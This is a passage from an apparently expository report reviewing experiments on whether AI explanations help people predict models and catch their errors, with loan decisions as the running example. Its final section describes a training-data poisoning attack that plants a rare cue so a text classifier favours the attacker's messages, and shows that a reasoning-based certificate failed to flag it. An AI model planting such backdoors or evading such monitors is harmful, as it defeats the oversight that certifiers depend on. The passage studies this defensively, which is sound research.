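Trees were useful as long as people could see them. On the mushroom data, participants with a tree on the screen predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% from memory. On the wine data, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Participants given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them, probably because it is easier to remember that alcohol counts strongly in favour than to remember a series of thresholds. An officer who works with a rule should therefore keep it in view.

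The better format depended on the data. For mushrooms, where the features affected the output in less regular ways, visible trees led to higher accuracy than visible weights (78.7% against 65.6%). For wine, people who had learned weights did better from memory than people who had learned a tree (72.3% against 63.9%). Earlier studies comparing the two formats also conflicted.

Someone who followed the displayed surrogate tree without mistakes would have scored 90%. Participants who could see the tree fell short of this by 11 points on one dataset and 15 on the other, although following it involved answering at most three questions per case. The limit was 90% because the surrogate did not always agree with the model. A guarantee of exact agreement would remove that limit, but would not by itself remove the participants' shortfall, which came from how they used the explanation.

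People found it much harder to change the output. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. Some of the failures with trees were probably due to the surrogate itself. A participant could move a wine's alcohol content just past the tree's threshold and change the tree's answer without changing the network's. The 90% agreement between the two applied only to unaltered cases and did not ensure that they switched at the same point. Participants with trees also tended to make smaller changes, probably because they remembered exact thresholds, and smaller changes are less likely to change the network's answer. A verifier could help by finding an altered application that the real model approves, which would give the officer a change that works.

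Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked 24 students to think aloud while doing these tasks. Instead of multiplying every weight by its feature, some students looked only at the largest weights or at whether a value seemed high or low. When they had to change an output, some repeated a change they had made before. The researchers built these shortcuts into CoXAM, a computer model of a reader who forgets things and balances accuracy against time. After they fitted it to each participant's answers, it reproduced each group's average prediction accuracy with a typical error of 1.8 points. Using the fitted model, they estimated that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the trials where they had to change the output. This estimate is less certain than the accuracy figures, because the researchers inferred the strategies from the answers and CoXAM fitted this task less closely.

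The 340 participants were also a selected group. Another 300 people, almost half of those who tried, did not take part because they could not read the explanations well enough to pass a simple comprehension test after the tutorial.

### Length and new terms

Researchers who compute formal explanations usually try to keep the number of features small. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether length is what makes rules hard to use. They hand-wrote sets of rules about which food or medicine to give imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether changing a fact would affect whether it was correct.

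The experiments varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. In a loan model, "stretched borrower" might mean someone with high debts and either low savings or a recent missed payment. In some versions of the rules, each new concept had a name and a definition on a separate line. In others, the rules spelled out the conditions each time.

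New concepts slowed readers more than length did. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time needed for a correct answer, so going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds. Each extra rule added about one second, and going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds. Repeating conditions had no significant effect.

Giving a concept its own name and definition slowed people further, by 8 to 13 seconds compared with rules that spelled out the same conditions in place. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The result is also a reason to doubt that program length measures how easy an explanation is to understand, because defining a term once and reusing it can shorten a description while making it slower to read. Professional terms may be different, because a loan officer already knows what "debt ratio" means, while the participants had to learn each concept during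 the task.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The participants had been told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they probably took more time over difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. An officer with a long queue may not have the extra time. If a new concept adds 20 seconds per application, she needs an extra half hour for every 90 applications. What-if questions reduced accuracy in most of the experiments and usually took longer to answer, which fits the difficulty people had in changing the network's output in the wine and mushroom study.

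Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others did not answer enough practice questions correctly. Many of those excluded may have been rushing to get paid. Still, the results describe people who could already use the rules, so they may underestimate how much complexity affects everyone else.

Very short explanations can also seem inadequate. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit model that mentioned one, two or three features. Participants described explanations with two or three features as understandable in more than 80% of ratings, compared with fewer than 75% for those with one. They considered one-feature explanations detailed enough in only about 35% of ratings, against 60% for three features. These results are preliminary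 and concern how explanations seem to people, and the heat-map experiment shows how far that can differ from what people understand. Still, they suggest that officers may be dissatisfied with a one-feature explanation even when it is complete.

### What readers add to a true explanation

People can also understand an explanation and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations described two models, a decision tree and a weighted formula, that predict disease risk from seven measurements such as glucose and body mass index. These models were simple enough that the researchers could make sure every explanation was exactly true, so errors in the explanations could not cause misunderstandings.

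Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall;
- a map of how the prediction for one person changed as two measurements varied;
- a counterfactual, such as "had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 30, the model would have predicted low risk";
- the complete model.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows that a measurement matters, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the correct answer for "increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk" is "impossible to infer".

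Participants correctly judged the settled statement 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the complete model. So they had difficulty with the counterfactual, which is a single sentence, and with a model simple enough to print in full. The result for the complete model is a problem for Rudin's proposal, because lay people may find even an interpretable model hard to read, although a trained officer might do much better.

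Participants did worse on statements left open by the explanations than on statements the explanations settled. Accuracy on the open statements was highest for the counterfactual, at only 39%. Across all eight questions, participants answered "cannot infer" 1.9 times on average, although it was the right answer four times. Those who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better at recognising the open ones. With the bar chart and the complete model, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

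Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. The comparison between the counterfactual and the two graphics fits this conclusion. The complete model fits it less well, because people found it hard to understand but were not significantly better at recognising its limits than with the graphics. "Cannot infer" is also a more debatable answer for the complete model, which can in principle be used to answer any question about its own behaviour. The broader finding, that people read too much into true explanations, doesn't depend on whether the easier explanations are also easier to misread.

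People who saw a counterfactual tended to assume that the two measurements it mentioned were the most important, which a counterfactual does not imply. Formal explanations are open to the same kind of misreading. An officer who reads one abductive explanation could take it for the only reason for the denial in the four-feature loan model.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and combining it with other kinds of explanation. The officer's screen could show "these two facts are enough for the denial, but other facts on the file may also be enough" and list the contrastive explanations below. Their experiment did not compare explanations with and without such warnings, so we do not know how much the warnings would help.

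### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare people who receive formally guaranteed explanations with people who receive similar explanations without a guarantee. Research on this question is spread across several fields, so one may exist.

The closest comparisons involve Anchors, a method that finds a short rule for a given case. With high probability, the model gives the same output for almost all nearby cases that satisfy the rule. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one study in which Anchors helped people predict a model more precisely and with less effort in some tasks, and another in which LIME made a model easier to predict than rule-based explanations did. But Anchors produces rules and LIME produces weights, so neither result shows whether the statistical guarantee made a difference.

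*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents EVA, which Fel describes as the first heat-map method for image networks with formal guarantees. The thesis also reports tests of heat-map methods with real users. The methods were good enough for finding biases in simple situations but did little to help people understand the models in complex ones. This finding is about heat maps in general, so it does not show whether a formal guarantee helps.

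A fair test would give two groups of people rules of the same length and wording. One group's rules would hold for every applicant they cover, and the other group's would have exceptions. Half of each group could also be told how reliable their rules are. This would separate the benefit of a true explanation from the effect of knowing that it is proven. That knowledge might lead people to check the model's decisions less carefully.

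## Do explanations help reviewers catch a model's errors?

An officer can understand an explanation and still accept a wrong denial, so the most direct test for oversight is whether people stop more of a model's errors when they have an explanation. Many researchers have run this test with explanations without formal guarantees. Most recent experiments found no reliable improvement in people's decisions, and some found that explanations made people more confident or less inclined to look at the evidence.

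### How equal accuracy can hide missed errors

A reviewer can go wrong by accepting a wrong output (overreliance) or by rejecting a correct one (underreliance). Let $p$ be the share of cases the model gets right, $a$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts and $o$ the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, so

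$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-o)$$

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, the loan officer reviewing its outputs accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
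| Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 10 | 14 |

If an experiment measured only accuracy, the explanations would appear to have no effect, even though the officer now misses four more errors. Accuracy is a poor measure of oversight because most outputs are correct. With this model, accepting an extra 1% of the correct outputs raises accuracy four times as much as accepting an extra 1% of the wrong ones lowers it. If the model were right 95% of the time, the ratio would be 19 to one.

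Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either would alone. The officer's 82 correct decisions with the model's help meet this standard if she would decide 75 cases correctly alone, since 82 also beats the model's 80. If she would decide 85 correctly alone, the model has made her less accurate.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments published up to 2025, of which 13 reported overreliance separately and eight reported underreliance. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy or agreement with the model, so the proportions for the whole field are probably lower.

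They also point out that when the officer accepts a wrong output, she may have made the same mistake without the model's help. Suppose she judges each case before seeing the output, and in six of the ten cases where she accepts a wrong output, she had already reached the same wrong answer. The model then changed her answer from right to wrong in only four cases. Of the 14 cases that she first judged correctly and the model got wrong, she kept her answer in ten, or 71%. Researchers call this share relative self-reliance. Its counterpart, relative AI reliance, is the share of her initial errors that she corrects when the model is right.

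Both measures require people to decide before they see the model's answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments included this step. Deciding first may make people more critical of the model, so an officer who sees the model's "deny" as soon as she opens the file might rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

### Shapley scores and fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of Shapley values, the scores that divide a model's output among its features. The versions differ in how they replace a missing feature. Some use a fixed value such as zero, while others draw values from past records or only from records similar to the case being explained. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

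The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from real card payments and from four public datasets on maternal health, income and credit. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw data. In some reviews, they received no explanation. For each case, they chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence.

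None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with reviews without an explanation, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times as high, and none of these ratios differed significantly from 1. Confidence rose most clearly with three versions, for which the odds of a higher rating were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high. For one version the ratio was only 1.02, although the paper's abstract describes the increase in confidence as consistent.

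These results do not rule out a useful gain in accuracy. For the version with the best ratio, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people decide 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, their accuracy with this version could range from about 77% to 87%.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it. Higher confidence without higher accuracy fits this concern. But they report only accuracy, not how often participants accepted wrong outputs, so overreliance could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Participants' accuracy fell sharply as the model's score moved further from the truth. They may have relied on the model's wrong scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

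The audit also compared people's ratings with standard computational measures of explanation quality, none of which predicted greater clarity or confidence. People were less confident when the Shapley values were concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume this makes an explanation easier to read. This is weaker evidence about short explanations than it may seem, because the bar chart always showed four features, regardless of how the values were spread over the rest.

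### Fact-checkers with the evidence in front of them

Fact-checkers who have the sources can often find out on the spot whether a model is right, which loan and fraud reviewers can rarely do. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to review a language model's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each came with a certainty score and two evidence documents that participants could open. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

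One group received the model's reasons for its verdict. A second group received the model's reasons for being certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. The third group received only the verdict and the score.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
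| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts. In each group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so neither kind of explanation clearly helped them tell the two apart. Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a difference of a few points.

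Participants who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. They may have saved time without losing accuracy, since they accepted wrong verdicts about as often as the group that read more. A few used the explanation to check the model, and one reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". But participants may also have read the explanation instead of the documents. If it had left out the one sentence that contradicted the verdict, anyone who read only the explanation would have missed it.

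Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people assess the verdicts successfully. The experiment cannot show this directly, because every group had the evidence, and people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. A pilot gives some support, because the first few testers, who had to judge the claims themselves with no time limit, often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit.

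### Loan decisions: scores, rules and counterfactuals

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) uses the task closest to the loan officer's. Its 288 participants, most of whom knew little about lending, approved or rejected eight loan applications. Some worked without a model, and some saw only the model's prediction, confidence and general accuracy. The others also saw similar past cases, feature scores, a rule or a counterfactual, which showed changes to the application that would reverse the model's output.

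Neither feature scores nor counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance ($p < 0.01$), though counterfactuals came closer ($p = 0.015$). The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on whether reviewers followed its predictions. The odds of following a high-confidence prediction were about 3.4 times those of following a low-confidence one, even though the researchers had chosen the eight cases so that half of the predictions were wrong at each confidence level.

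When Cau and Spano later separated the cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong, counterfactuals looked more useful. If their regression uses the usual coding, counterfactuals made the odds of a correct decision about 2.4 times as high when the model was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. A bank would want this pattern, but Cau and Spano read the results differently, as a sign that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct predictions. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores.

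*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined part of these data with a hiring experiment, for a total of 242 participants. It compared local explanations, which scored the features of one application, with what Cau and Spano call model-centric ones. When the model was right, people with local explanations made more correct decisions. The regression implies an increase from 49% to 59% for hesitant predictions and from 73% to 81% for confident ones.

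When a hesitant model was wrong, the effect of local explanations seemed to depend on people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy demanding thinking. The explanations reduced overreliance among people who scored low on this trait and increased it among those who scored high. The evidence is thin, with 133 decisions divided among four combinations of trait and explanation, and $p = 0.041$. The percentages in the text also do not match the printed regression. Among people with a low score, overreliance fell from 28% to 11% according to the text, but the regression implies a fall from 81% to 62% in the hiring task.

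In the loan task, the "model-centric" group received rules from Anchors, which are local explanations too. The loan data therefore compare scores with rules, and don't show whether a global or a local surrogate is better for catching errors.

### What earlier experiments had found

The 2026 results fit a pattern already seen in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which used models about as accurate as the participants so that each could correct the other. People and models together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

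Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed some participants how a simple model calculated apartment prices. Those who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But participants who saw how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Rudin's proposal would remove the risk of a false explanation, but this experiment suggests a bank would still have to test whether its officers notice unusual cases.

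Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change how people used a model's advice in a task about choosing healthier meals. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the model's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, although people tended to dislike the most effective ones. Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list such designs among the interventions with a positive effect, while Cau and Spano report that letting people request explanations did not significantly reduce overreliance in their hiring experiment.

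The form of an explanation can matter too. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues compared three styles: inductive explanations, which gave examples, deductive ones, which applied general rules, and abductive ones, which pointed to the most likely reason. "Abductive" here does not mean a provably sufficient set of features. They asked 659 people to classify handwritten digits and 665 to judge whether reviews were positive or negative.

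When the network was confident about a digit, people who saw examples agreed with it more often and made fewer correct classifications than people who saw no explanation. The harm was greatest when the network was wrong. This is plausible because a network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 can display several real 9s that resemble that 4. In the review task, no explanation style changed accuracy significantly.

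In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues had 184 non-experts decide whether to buy or sell shares. When the model was confident, people made better decisions with abductive or deductive explanations than with examples. Both papers give reason to be careful with examples, but neither identifies an explanation style that works in every task.

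Most of these participants were not professionals, but Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding heat maps to the X-rays did not significantly reduce the harm. Medical expertise evidently does not ensure that a doctor will recognise from a highlighted area of an image that a model is relying on a bad reason.

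*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from many experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI on their own, and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. This average covers many kinds of explanation and task, so some explanations may still help.

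### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain from it, which may explain the mixed results. In their experiments, participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Finding a route through a large maze is hard, but checking whether a marked route runs into a wall is much easier. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money people could earn for a correct answer.

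A simple version of the argument can be written as an inequality. Let $c$ be the time a check takes, $q$ the officer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check reveals the error and $L$ the cost of missing it, measured in time. The check is worth making if

$$c < q\,d\,L$$

Suppose the officer thinks that one denial in 20 is wrong, that checking would catch half of the wrong denials, and that missing one is as bad as losing two hours of work. The right-hand side is then $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 120 = 3$ minutes. Checking all forty fields of an application at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes, so she accepts the denial. If an explanation correctly narrows the search to two fields without making errors harder to find, the check takes one minute and is worth doing.

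An explanation can also make the officer less likely to check the output. If it sounds so convincing that she now estimates the chance of an error at one in 100, the check is worth only 36 seconds to her, and she skips it even though it now takes much less time. This could explain why researchers sometimes find that explanations increase acceptance of both correct and wrong outputs.

The fact-checking experiment is consistent with the idea that people check evidence more often when checking takes less effort. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of participants followed links to outside sources. When the documents were one click away on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The tasks differed in other ways, so convenience may not explain the whole gap.

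Loan decisions are harder to check than mazes. If an explanation cites high debts, the loan officer can quickly check whether the debt figure still includes a repaid car loan, but not whether an applicant with correctly recorded debts would repay the new loan. An explanation is therefore more likely to help her catch errors in the file than errors in what the model has learned about lending.

### Would a guarantee change the results?

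The explanations in these experiments could fail for several reasons, and a proven guarantee would remove only some of them. In the fact-checking study, the language model's stated reasons might not have determined its verdict. Shapley values can give a high score to a feature that made no difference to the decision. Such a guarantee would rule out these errors, and the heat-map experiment discussed earlier suggests that errors like these can stop people from learning how a model behaves.

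A proof would also make the officer's check for errors in the file more reliable. Suppose a verifier has shown that debts and job tenure are enough for the denial, whatever the other 38 fields contain. If she confirms that both entries are correct, she knows that correcting a mistake elsewhere on the form would not change the decision, so she needs to check only two fields instead of forty. An ordinary explanation gives her no such assurance, since it may have left out the field with the mistake. If one of the two entries is wrong, she still has to run the model again, because other facts may also be enough for a denial. None of the experiments above tested this use of an explanation.

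A guarantee would help much less if the officer does not look for errors or cannot recognise them. The apartment-price experiment is the best evidence for this, because participants saw the model's actual calculation and still missed its large mistakes. The specifications in the temporal-logic study were also exact, but people approved rules that allowed a loss.

The word "proved" could even make oversight worse. If an officer took it to mean that the denial was justified, she would lower her estimate of $q$, although the model would be wrong as often as before.

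Two experiments tested explanations that are closer in form to guaranteed ones. In Cau and Spano's loan study, the Anchors rules carried a statistical guarantee for similar applications. These rules did not significantly improve accuracy, but each group had only about 48 people. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range for each feature instead of a single value. The ranges form a box, much like the regions in which researchers certify a surrogate. The method that computes them aims to make the model's output meet a chosen target throughout the box.

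In one study, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. Those who received ranges made smaller errors than those who received no explanation, and they later chose more often to let the model estimate for them. People who received feature scores or single-value counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not fully support the paper's claim that ranges are superior.

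Ranges did not significantly help participants predict the model's output for new houses. The greater willingness to rely on the model may have been sensible, since the model usually made smaller errors than the participants did. The experiment did not vary the model's accuracy or test whether participants could spot its bad estimates, so it does not show whether they would have followed the model when it was badly wrong.

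A test with guaranteed explanations would need about 330 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 36% to 26%, even if every decision were independent. If a bank's model is wrong 5% of the time, each group would have to review about 6,600 outputs. Researchers can reduce the number of reviews by adding wrong outputs on purpose, as most of these experiments did, but officers who see errors in half of their cases may be more alert than they would be at work.

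## What certifiers and reviewers could do with a guaranteed explanation

Both certifiers and loan officers could use a guaranteed explanation. Certifiers, such as an outside auditor or the bank's own validation team, have to approve a model before officers start working with it. They may have weeks for the job, specialised software and access to the model's weights. The officer is a reviewer, who judges one application at a time and has a few minutes for each.

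A proof that takes four hours, as some do for image networks, is too slow for an officer with an applicant waiting, but certifiers can run it overnight. They can also check whether a property holds for all possible applicants, which case-by-case review cannot do. However, the officer may know facts that no proof about the model includes, such as the repaid car loan.

### Checking whether a protected attribute mattered

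Suppose certifiers want to know whether a woman's sex affected the denial of her loan. If a sufficient set of features leaves out sex, then changing her sex while the set stays fixed cannot change the decision, even if other omitted features change at the same time. The check has three steps:

1. Fix every feature of the application except sex.
2. Find out whether the output can still change. For a single field with few values, it is enough to run the model once per value.
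3. If the output cannot change, the fixed features are sufficient, and the deletion algorithm can shorten them to an abductive explanation without sex. If it can change, sex is what Marques-Silva calls a necessary feature, one that appears in every abductive explanation of the decision.

A decision can pass this check even though the model treats women worse. Suppose the four-feature loan model denies women who have held their job for less than two years and anyone who is behind on an existing loan from the bank. If a woman meets both conditions, the existing loan and the late repayments form a sufficient set that doesn't include sex. But if she catches up on her repayments, the model will still deny her, while it would approve a man with the same file. A lender that reported only the late repayments would hide the rule about women.

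Certifiers can find such rules by checking the whole model instead of one decision. If $i$ is the protected attribute and $F$ the set of all features, the verifier looks for two possible applications $x$ and $x'$ such that

$$x_{F \setminus \{i\}} = x'_{F \setminus \{i\}} \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \neq f(x')$$

If no such pair exists, the attribute doesn't affect the model's output for anyone. A bank can also ensure this by leaving the field out of the model, which makes the proof trivial.

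Neither version of the check rules out proxies, which are features that carry much of the same information as the protected attribute. Suppose a bank's model never sees ethnicity and denies every applicant from a certain postcode area whose debts exceed 40% of income. In one ethnic group, 60% of members live in that area, compared with 10% in another. If 30% of the people in each group have debts that high, wherever they live, the rule denies 18% of the first group and 3% of the second. The postcode and the debts are a sufficient set, and changing an applicant's ethnicity but not her postcode would not change the decision. The proof misses the disparity because it holds the postcode fixed, and the groups differ mainly in where they live. To find the disparity, certifiers need data on real applicants and their denial rates by group. They then have to judge whether the bank has a good reason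 to use the postcode.

A fixed feature can even determine the protected attribute. If the verifier considers only possible applicants, and everyone with "maternity leave last year" on file is recorded as female, a sufficient set that includes this field never needs to include sex. The proof then covers only women, so it doesn't show how the model treats men.

### Knowing when an explanation applies

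Certifiers choose how much error to tolerate, compute the certified regions (boxes or cubes) in which each explanation holds, and measure how many past applicants fall inside them. When the officer opens an applicant's file, a program shows the explanation only if the applicant is inside its region.

Certifiers should also check which applicants fall outside the certified regions. If self-employed people make up 10% of applicants but 40% of those without a certified explanation, officers will have to judge many self-employed applicants with less information.

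A study of war damage to bridges gives an example of withholding a conclusion in this way. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis reanalyse satellite radar data on 17 bridges near Kyiv. Applying a simple threshold to the change in the radar signal classifies ten of them as damaged. For two of the ten, the data from before the shelling are unreliable, so the procedure refers those two to an engineer for inspection and confirms only the other eight. The grade that triggers inspection measures data quality, not whether an explanation is true, and the paper presents the case only as an illustration.

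### Sending disagreements to a person

A surrogate that covers all applicants can also help select cases for review. The bank runs the model and the surrogate on every application and sends the case to an officer if their outputs differ. In such a case the surrogate's explanation is false, so the officer should not see it as a reason for the decision.

Whether the model itself is likely to be wrong depends on how accurate the surrogate is. Let $a_f$ and $a_g$ be the accuracy of the model and the surrogate, and let $d$ be the share of cases on which they disagree. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the model is wrong in a share of the disagreements equal to

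$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a_f - a_g}{d}\right)$$

Suppose the model is right about 90% of applicants and the surrogate about 88%, and they disagree on 5%. Among 10,000 applications, they disagree on 500, and the model is wrong on 150 of those. An officer who reviews the disagreements therefore finds a model error in 30% of cases, compared with 10% if the bank picks cases at random. Where the two agree, the model is wrong in only 9% of cases.

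In this example, the trigger still misses most errors because the surrogate repeats 850 of the model's 1,000 mistakes. If the surrogate were right about only 85% of applicants, the model would be right in every disagreement, and the trigger would find no errors. A surrogate with an exact guarantee never disagrees with the model, so it cannot serve as a trigger. A bank that wants a second opinion would do better to train an interpretable model on actual repayments than to train one to imitate $f$.

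Banks can only estimate these accuracies, because they rarely learn whether someone they turned down would have repaid. The formula is easiest to apply in areas such as medical diagnosis, where later tests can show which diagnosis was right.

### Checking the proof with a second program

Certifiers may not want to trust the bank's software, which could contain a bug or have been set up to give a convenient answer. For some models, they can check an explanation with a much simpler program of their own.

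A checker can confirm the explanation $\{3,4\}$ for the applicant $(1,1,1,1)$ in the four-feature loan model with three runs of the model, however the bank found the explanation. The first run is on $(0,0,1,1)$, which has the fewest "yes" answers of any application that shares the applicant's values for features 3 and 4. The model denies this application and, being monotone, must deny all the others too. The checker then runs the model on $(0,0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$. The model approves both, so neither feature is superfluous.

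For other models, the last two runs work the same way, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it. Confirming that no counterexample exists is harder. Many solvers can record their reasoning as a long list of small steps, which a short program can check without repeating the search. In 2024, Marques-Silva called certifying solvers' answers a hallmark of automated reasoning, but he left certified explanations for non-monotone models to future research.

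Even a checked proof may describe a different model from the one the officers use, so the checker also has to confirm that the solver's logical translation matches that model. If the bank retrains the model, the old proofs no longer apply. Certifiers can detect outdated proofs by storing a digital fingerprint of the model file with each proof.

### Certifying the reasons as well as the predictions

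Shakhovska and colleagues argue that certifiers have focused on how well a model predicts and neglected how it reaches its predictions. They propose two certificates, and the conditions under which a model qualifies for both form its competence envelope. Outside that envelope, the system should decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

The prediction certificate uses a conformal method, in which the model gives a set of answers rather than one. The set may contain both "will repay" and "will default" when the prediction is uncertain. Past cases with known outcomes determine how large the sets must be to include the right answer 90% of the time. The share of sets that include the right answer is called coverage, and the certificate requires at least 88% coverage on new cases.

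The explanation certificate tracks the model's reasons. It starts from a profile $\varphi$, a list of how strongly each feature influences the model overall, and compares it with a reference profile $\varphi^0$ from a model trained on plenty of data:

$$S = 1 - \cos(\varphi, \varphi^0)$$

$S$ is 0 if the two profiles give the features the same relative influence, and it grows as they diverge. The certificate requires $S$ to be at most 0.20.

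The central theorem shows that a model can pass every test of its predictions on the available data and still have a serious flaw. Suppose a loan application has a field for whether the person applied through a partner website that the bank has not opened yet, so the field is "no" in all the data available for certification. One model ignores the field, and a second model is identical except that it gives the field an enormous weight. Both models produce the same outputs on all the data, so they get the same result on any test computed from those outputs, including accuracy and coverage. Once the website opens, the second model's decisions change for everyone who uses it. In an artificial test of this construction, accuracy after the change was 82% for the sound model and 41% for the flawed one.

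The theorem is correct, but it covers only tests on data like those used for certification. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under this restriction, certifiers who cannot see a model's weights or internal signals cannot rule out such flaws before the model goes into use. They suggest audits at the supplier's premises or depositing the weights with a third party. But certifiers could get around the restriction by making up an application with the new field set to "yes" and running both models on it, which would show the difference at once. Access matters more when the flaw depends on a combination of features. If it appears only when 20 yes-or-no fields have particular values, a random application triggers it about once in a million tries, and a verifier with access to the weights has a much better chance of finding it.

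The main experiments used text. In one, a simple linear model used the wording of 30,066 messages in Telegram war-reporting channels to predict which ones people would forward widely. The table shows four situations in which the researchers measured the certificates.

| Situation | Coverage | Change in reasons ($S$) | Prediction certificate | Explanation certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on only 300 messages | 91% | 0.33 | holds | fails |
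| 70% of the model's weights removed to save computing power | 88% | 0.26 | holds | fails |
| Model from January used on messages from May | 82% | within the limit | fails | holds |
| Attacker has planted a cue in the training data | 90% | 0.18 | holds | holds |

The first three rows support using two certificates, since each detected a problem that the other would have missed. The same pattern appeared in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate and in several other kinds of model. But part of the pattern follows from the definitions. Conformal sets grow when a model is poor, so they keep their coverage even after training on few examples. A linear model's profile consists of its weights, which are the same in May as in January, so $S$ can hardly change when the messages do.

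In the fourth row, an attacker adds a rare cue to most of the widely forwarded messages in the training data. The model learns to associate the cue with forwarding, and the attacker can then attach it to any message. At the highest dose, the model wrongly classified 88% of the attacker's messages as likely to spread, up from 28% without the attack. Accuracy on similarly poisoned test data rose from 73% to 89%, so the model seemed to be improving. Of these measurements, only $S$ showed any sign of the attack. This is useful evidence for monitoring a model's reasons, but $S$ rose only from 0.10 to 0.18 and never reached the limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have kept both certificates under the paper's own criterion.

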